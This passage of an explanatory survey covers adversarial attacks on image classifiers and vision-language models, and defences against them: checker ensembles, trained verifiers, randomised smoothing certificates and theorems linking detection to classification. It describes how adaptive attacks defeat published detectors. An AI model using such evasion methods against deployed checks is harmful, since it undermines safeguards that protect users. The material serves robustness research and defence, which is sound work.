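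The third combination used feature squeezing, which the ORCA team also tried. Its detector compares a classifier's predictions on the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On CIFAR-10, evading this comparison took smaller changes (0.60) than fooling the classifier on the version with fewer colours alone (0.95). Adding a condition should not make an attack easier, so the attack on the single component was probably not the best possible. Smaller changes than those measured in these experiments might therefore also have worked.

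He and colleagues consider all three combinations broken because the changes remained small. The combinations might still help when there is a fixed limit on how much the attacker can change a picture. If a combination makes the attacker change the picture 60 or 80 per cent more, some pictures that were vulnerable at a limit of 8/255 may no longer be. The experiments used small pictures and models trained on the same data, so they don't show how well unrelated modern checkers would do.

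*Obfuscated Gradients* followed in 2018 with tests of nine defences accepted at a single conference. One defence, which cleaned the image with a generative model, fell from a claimed 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent. Another, which encoded pixel values in discrete steps and added adversarial training, fell from 80 per cent to 30, below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training.

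Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the thirteen defences mentioned at the beginning. They chose these defences as instructive examples, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail. But they do show that developers who test their own defence with a poor adaptive attack can miss its weaknesses.

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that resembles a panel of checkers. It processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In a re-evaluation the same year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr lowered its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 62 to 11 per cent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The randomness and the way of combining predictions had kept earlier attacks from finding useful gradients. All the predictions came from one network, though,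 so its checkers were much more closely related than DETR and PaliGemma are.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

One response is to train the checker against an informed attacker from the start. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave a classifier unchanged and train a second network to verify its labels. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to correctly label images that mislead the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. After training, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns the classifier's label too low a probability. The threshold is set to reject about 5 per cent of clean images.

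The table shows the percentage of images the procedure accepted, out of those on which an informed attack had already fooled the classifier. Lower is better. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger pictures of objects. The older detectors also faced attacks aimed at them.

| Images | New verifier, 8/255 per pixel value | Four older detectors, 8/255 per pixel value | New verifier, limit on total change |
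|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57 | 98–100 | 96 |
| SVHN | 57 | 97–99 | 95 |
| STL-10 | 51 | Nearly 100 | 38 |

Under the usual per-pixel limit, the new verifier stopped a little under half of the attacks that fooled the classifier, while the older ones stopped almost none. The results hardly changed with two attack methods not used in training. The improvement came from training on attacks. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving out this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 54 to 99.8 per cent and lowered the AUC from 82 to 1 per cent.

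The verifier did badly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the limit applied to the total change instead of to each pixel value. The limit was 3.0, with total change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes and pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture by 8/255 gives a total of only about 1.7, so the verifier was tested on larger changes than any in its training. The same change to every value in an STL-10 picture of the usual size gives about 5.2, so the better result on STL-10 may partly reflect a limit that is stricter for larger pictures.

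This defence needs no retraining of the protected classifier, but its verifier needs adversarial training, which checking was supposed to avoid. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also start from a copy of the classifier and use its gradients to produce the training images, which a renter could not do. A renter could use a ready-made hardened checker instead, but this experiment does not show how well that would work.

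Khanmohammadi and colleagues had less success with adversarial training. They trained small networks, called probes, to judge from a vision-language model's internal state whether its answer was right. On POPE with Gemma, the lightest training gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The heaviest raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. None of their probes was both useful on clean images and clearly better than chance under attack. This is consistent with Vashagh and Razavi-Far's result, because they trained the whole verifier, while the probes could not change the representation they read. Training the verifier also reduced accuracy on clean images. It was right on 85.7 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.4 per cent for the classifier.

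### Attacks meant for something else

Security researchers generally accept a defence only if it withstands an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner ask developers to show that such an attacker cannot evade a detector; success against an unaware attacker is not enough for them. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack defeats the defence. If a procedure stops an attacker's first images, the attacker also has a reason to find out why.

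The opposing argument is that many deployed systems seldom face an attacker who has studied them. They are more likely to receive images that someone altered to mislead a popular model and then posted online. Some artists alter their pictures to stop image generators from learning their style, and those pictures also reach search engines and captioning services. These services are unlikely to face an attacker with full access to every checker. Dropping a check that takes little compute just because such an attacker could defeat it would leave more errors uncorrected.

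The two positions imply different interpretations of a test in which the attacker did not target the checker. Under the first, such a test can only rule a defence out. A detector that misses attacks by someone unaware of it will certainly miss attacks by someone who knows about it, but passing the test shows almost nothing about security. In one of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' experiments, averaging a confidence score over noisy copies of the image kept the score's AUROC at 0.78 under a transferred attack, but the AUROC fell to 0.20 when the attack took the averaging into account.

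For the second position, the same test estimates how often the service will be wrong, provided that the test images resemble those it will receive. That condition is hard to meet because the result depends on the surrogate, the budget and the attack method. Six of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested did worse than expected against a stronger attack, even though the attacker didn't know about them. The estimate also goes out of date. If many services adopted the same protected model and checkers, attackers would have more reason to target that combination, and more of the altered images in circulation would fool it.

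ORCA's 85 per cent accuracy with mPLUG-Owl under the Adversarial Illusions attack can therefore be a reasonable estimate for a service that captions holiday photographs and occasionally receives an image altered to mislead a model like ImageBind. A bank that reads photographed cheques should give the figure little weight, because a forger can keep trying and gains from a single success.

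## What can be proved with query access alone

A bank that reads photographed cheques needs a certificate, which is a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a stated size, because a good test score covers only the attacks that someone tried. A defender can obtain a certificate by querying the model, without adversarial training or access to its weights, but for photographs it covers only attacks far below the usual limit on attack size.

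### Voting over noisy copies

The method is randomised smoothing, one of the three kinds of defence that NIST lists as still effective. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies it to any classifier f. The method makes many copies of the image x, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, labels each copy with f, and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

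Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the commonest label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The distance is Euclidean, so it measures the total change to the image rather than the largest change to any one value.

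For the photograph of the cat on the sofa, if σ = 0.5 and the model answers "no dog" on 90 per cent of the noisy copies and "dog" on 10 per cent, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case among models that fit these percentages. A perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by its length, ‖δ‖. The model most affected by this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 1.28σ away from x, and answers "dog" to everything beyond it. After the shift, it still answers "no dog" on a share Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ) of the copies. This share is more than half if ‖δ‖ is below 1.28σ, or 0.64. Any other model that answers "no dog" on 90 per cent of the copies before the shift does so on at least this share afterwards.

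The argument doesn't depend on how f works or was trained, so it applies even when f is a service that can only be queried. No larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same two probabilities whose answer changes.

The defender computes the certificate on the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still covers the original image, because distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original would have got the same answer.

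### Less than half a brightness step

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255, or 8 brightness steps, moves the image a distance of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2, which is 19 times the certified 0.64. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 0.4 of a step. An attacker who changes each value by 8 steps can change only about 417 values, or 0.3 per cent of the image, and stay within the certified region.

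More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. The table shows results at the best noise level for each radius, for ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained for smoothing.

| Radius | Noise, σ | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

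The number of queries also limits the certified radius. Since pA can't be observed exactly, the method counts answers and uses a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the user in the example sends 100 copies and gets "no dog" on 90, the bound is only about 0.77, and the radius falls from 0.64 to just under 0.4. Even if all n answers agree, the certified radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). At σ = 0.5 this limit is 0.75 for 100 queries, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000, so a thousand times as many queries increases the radius only about two and a half times. Certifying a distance of 12.2 with 100,000 unanimous answers would take a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to full brightness.

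Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image to certify it, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. With a rented model that answers one query per second, this would take 28 hours. A service that accepts many queries at once would be faster, but the user would still pay for every query.

Finding the winning label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close to decide. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker can force an abstention by altering an image to bring the vote close to a tie, without making the smoothed classifier wrong.

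### A denoiser in front of a rented model

At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each pixel value by more than a hundred brightness steps. Its total length is about 194, roughly 300 times that of the perturbation it protects against. Most models were not trained on such noisy images. If a model guesses on them, either its pA is low and its radius is tiny, or its most common answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their classifiers on noisy images, which someone with only query access cannot do.

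Denoised smoothing, the method of Salman and colleagues, solves the problem with a separate network that removes noise from each noisy copy before it goes to the rented model. The theorem holds for any function, so it covers the denoiser and the model together as one classifier. For the query-only case, Salman and colleagues trained denoisers using other, public classifiers, and they applied the method to commercial image-recognition services.

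In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier. Without training either part further, they certified correct answers for 71 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49 per cent for Cohen and colleagues.

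The certificate also holds against an attacker who knows σ and has the weights of both the denoiser and the model. Most measured results for checking procedures depend on what the attacker knows, so the certificate is much stronger in this respect. But a denoiser can only restore what the noise leaves visible. If a small dog in the shade disappears under the noise, the model may answer "no dog" on nearly every copy, and the user gets a large certified radius for a wrong answer.

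Smoothing a vision-language model also requires answers that can match, because it takes a vote across noisy copies of the image. Yes-or-no answers work, but a model rarely writes the same caption for two copies. A user can instead reduce each caption to a fixed question, such as whether it mentions a dog, and count those answers. Each object then has its own certified radius and a 0.1 per cent risk of an invalid certificate. Across all 80 kinds of object in COCO, the risk that at least one certificate is invalid could reach 8 per cent.

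PDA votes over paraphrases of a question. It borrows from smoothing but varies the words, not the pixels, so this theorem does not certify its robustness.

### Random noise without a proof

Noise can also help against larger perturbations, but without the guarantee. In their 2026 study of image encoders, Malik and colleagues added random noise to the images given to a version of LLaVA with unhardened CLIP. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know which noise would be added. Under the strongest attack, the noise raised the model's scores from close to zero to about the level of hardened models, and it barely reduced performance on clean images. Most of the gain remained when the attacker averaged the search over many noisy versions of the image.

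Malik and colleagues traced the effect to the image vectors. As they increased the noise, the cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In a hardened model it stayed at about 0.95, so noise had little to correct. They take this to mean that a perturbation puts an unhardened model's vectors in an unstable position, and random changes tend to move them back towards the original. Warning unhardened models in the prompt that the image might be adversarial hardly helped against the same attack.

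A user with only query access can add noise to images as easily as anyone else, but Malik and colleagues warn that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries". They call the method a practical black-box defence, meaning that the attacker may have the model's weights but does not know everything the user does to the image. They tested it with an attack that averages over noise, which is already a fairly serious test. A better attack might still defeat it, as happened with the randomised resizing defence, which also seemed to work at first.

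Another recent defence comes with a theorem but needs more access. Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, alter the incoming image to lower a quantity they call its energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the model's score for class k. Energy is low when at least one score is high. The method follows the gradient of E for a few steps within a small distance of the image. For a classifier with two classes, Mirza and colleagues prove that one step restores the right answer if the scores change linearly near the image and the true class contributes a sufficiently larger gradient than the false one.

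A user with only query access cannot compute that gradient. The theorem also does not certify a particular picture, because its conditions depend on the true class, which the user is trying to find out. Smoothing does not require knowing the true class, since the user gets the radius by counting answers.

### A robust detector would yield a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an altered image is as hard as working out what it shows, up to a factor of two in distance, if computing time doesn't matter.

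Let D be a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. D is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. One can use D to build a classifier C that never rejects. Given an image z, C searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and returns D's label for it.

Suppose an attacker has moved x to z, a distance of at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and D accepts x. Any accepted image w that the search finds lies within ε/2 of z and therefore, by the triangle inequality, within ε of x. Since D is robust at that distance and accepts w, D's label for w is correct. C is therefore robust at ε/2. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

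The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepted a wrongly labelled image at distance ε from the original, the image halfway between them would need the right label because the classifier is robust, and the wrong label because the detector accepted the other image, which is impossible.

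Replacing the search with a certificate makes this reverse construction practical. A user of smoothing could reject every image whose certified radius is below 0.64. If the smoothed model labels an original image correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.64, any altered version up to 1.28 away would then get either the right answer or a rejection. Allowing rejections thus doubles the guaranteed distance, although 1.28 is still far below 12.2.

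The first construction has no such shortcut, because C would have to search a 150,528-dimensional space for an image that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to judge claims rather than to build classifiers. C needs no more training data than D, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. So a detector that performs far better than the best classifiers do at half the distance is either also a breakthrough in classification or less robust than it seems.

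Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One had a claimed accuracy of 75 per cent on CIFAR-10, counting rejections of attacked images as successes, at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. The best classifier of the time reached 30 per cent at half that distance. Another reportedly resisted changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Proven results fit the theorem far better. The best certified classifier he cites reached 39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

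The same test could have raised doubts about Multi-Shield's result against the simple attack. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Multi-Shield failed on 7.3 per cent of clean images and 8.2 per cent of attacked ones at 8/255. If no attack could do better, Multi-Shield would handle at least 84.5 per cent of images correctly both clean and attacked, which implies that a classifier with that accuracy under attack at 4/255 exists. The best such classifier Tramèr cites had an accuracy of 79 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because that classifier used no extra training data, while Multi-Shield relies on CLIP, which was trained on a great deal of data. But the doubts would have been justified, since the informed attack lowered Multi-Shield's score to about 20 per cent.

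The theorem can cast doubt on a claim about a detector but cannot refute it. Classification may be much easier with unlimited computing at the moment of use, in which case a good detector need not imply a practical breakthrough. Tramèr knows of no way to exploit this but does not rule it out. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to sticker attacks, which people usually measure by the area the stickers cover.

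### When correcting is possible and detecting is not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the same two aims, but they limit the attacker's and defender's data or computing time rather than how far an input may change. The defender trains a model, the attacker sends it inputs, and the defender responds. A defender using detection flags adversarial inputs, while one using mitigation gives good answers to them with much less effort than training took. Each defence must work against every attacker within the resource limits without doing much harm on ordinary inputs.

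For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A defender who can mitigate an attack by computing the right label can also detect it, by comparing that label with the model's and raising an alarm if they differ. Conversely, a detector already provides a weak form of mitigation if the defender may refuse to answer.

The comparison fails for generative tasks, such as captioning, because two different outputs can both be correct. The vote among five vision-language models in MirrorCheck's tests has this problem. Gluch and Goldwasser construct two generative tasks in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. The scarce resource is training data in one task and computing time in the other.

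Both proofs rest on strong cryptographic assumptions. They need encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it. The first also needs unforgeable digital signatures and short proofs that reveal nothing but the truth of a statement. The second also needs problems that cannot be solved faster by computing in parallel, and a way to prove that a long computation was done correctly. The tasks in these proofs are artificial, and nothing suggests that describing photographs is like them.

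*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) contains the same two kinds of separation. It also shows that a classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, with a quadratic gap between the resources involved. Here, as in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which relates such attacks to defences and watermarks, a transferable attack must fool every defender within the resource limits, whereas in experiments it need only fool a second model. Public-key encryption makes it possible to construct tasks with such an attack. On those tasks, adding checkers would not help as long as the whole panel stayed within the limits. It is unknown whether any natural question about photographs is like this.

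### Certificates for several models

Smoothing can certify a whole checking procedure, because the theorem allows f to be any function, even a random one. So f can combine the protected model, its checkers and the rule that turns their answers into a verdict. The user runs the entire procedure on each noisy copy and counts the final verdicts. Unlike the argument from agreement, the certificate doesn't require the models to fail independently. If they make the same errors, the fraction of correct verdicts falls and the radius shrinks, but the certificate is still valid.

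Checkers would then be worth having if they made the verdict steadier under noise. If the protected model alone is right on 70 per cent of noisy copies and the procedure is right on 90 per cent, the radius at σ = 0.5 grows from 0.26 to 0.64. If noise confuses all the models on the same copies, the radius hardly grows. A few hundred noisy photographs would be enough for a first estimate, but a full certificate would take far more computing time. A procedure like ORCA takes about 33 times as long as the protected model, so running it on 100,000 copies would take about as long as 3.3 million runs of that model.

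Certifying each checker separately and then taking a majority vote takes less computation. If two of three checkers return "no dog" with certified radii of 0.8 and 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can have changed either answer, so it cannot have changed the majority, whatever the third checker returns. The risk that either certificate is invalid is at most 0.2 per cent.

An experiment by Malik and colleagues shows that resistance to attack depends on how the models are combined. They gave one language model the vectors from two image encoders and attacked the combination with full access. With the hardened encoder AdvXL-G alone, the caption score on COCO was 75.6 under attack at 8/255. Adding plain CLIP raised the clean score from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the attacked score to 10.9, almost as low as with CLIP alone. The hardened encoder could not offset the misled one because the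 language model had no rule limiting either encoder's influence.

A panel that abstains when its members disagree is a detector, so Tramèr's theorem applies to it. If the panel withstood every perturbation of 8/255 on yes-or-no questions, a classifier that withstands 4/255 on the same questions would also exist. Someone who measures near-perfect protection with unhardened checkers should therefore suspect that the attack was too weak before crediting the panel.
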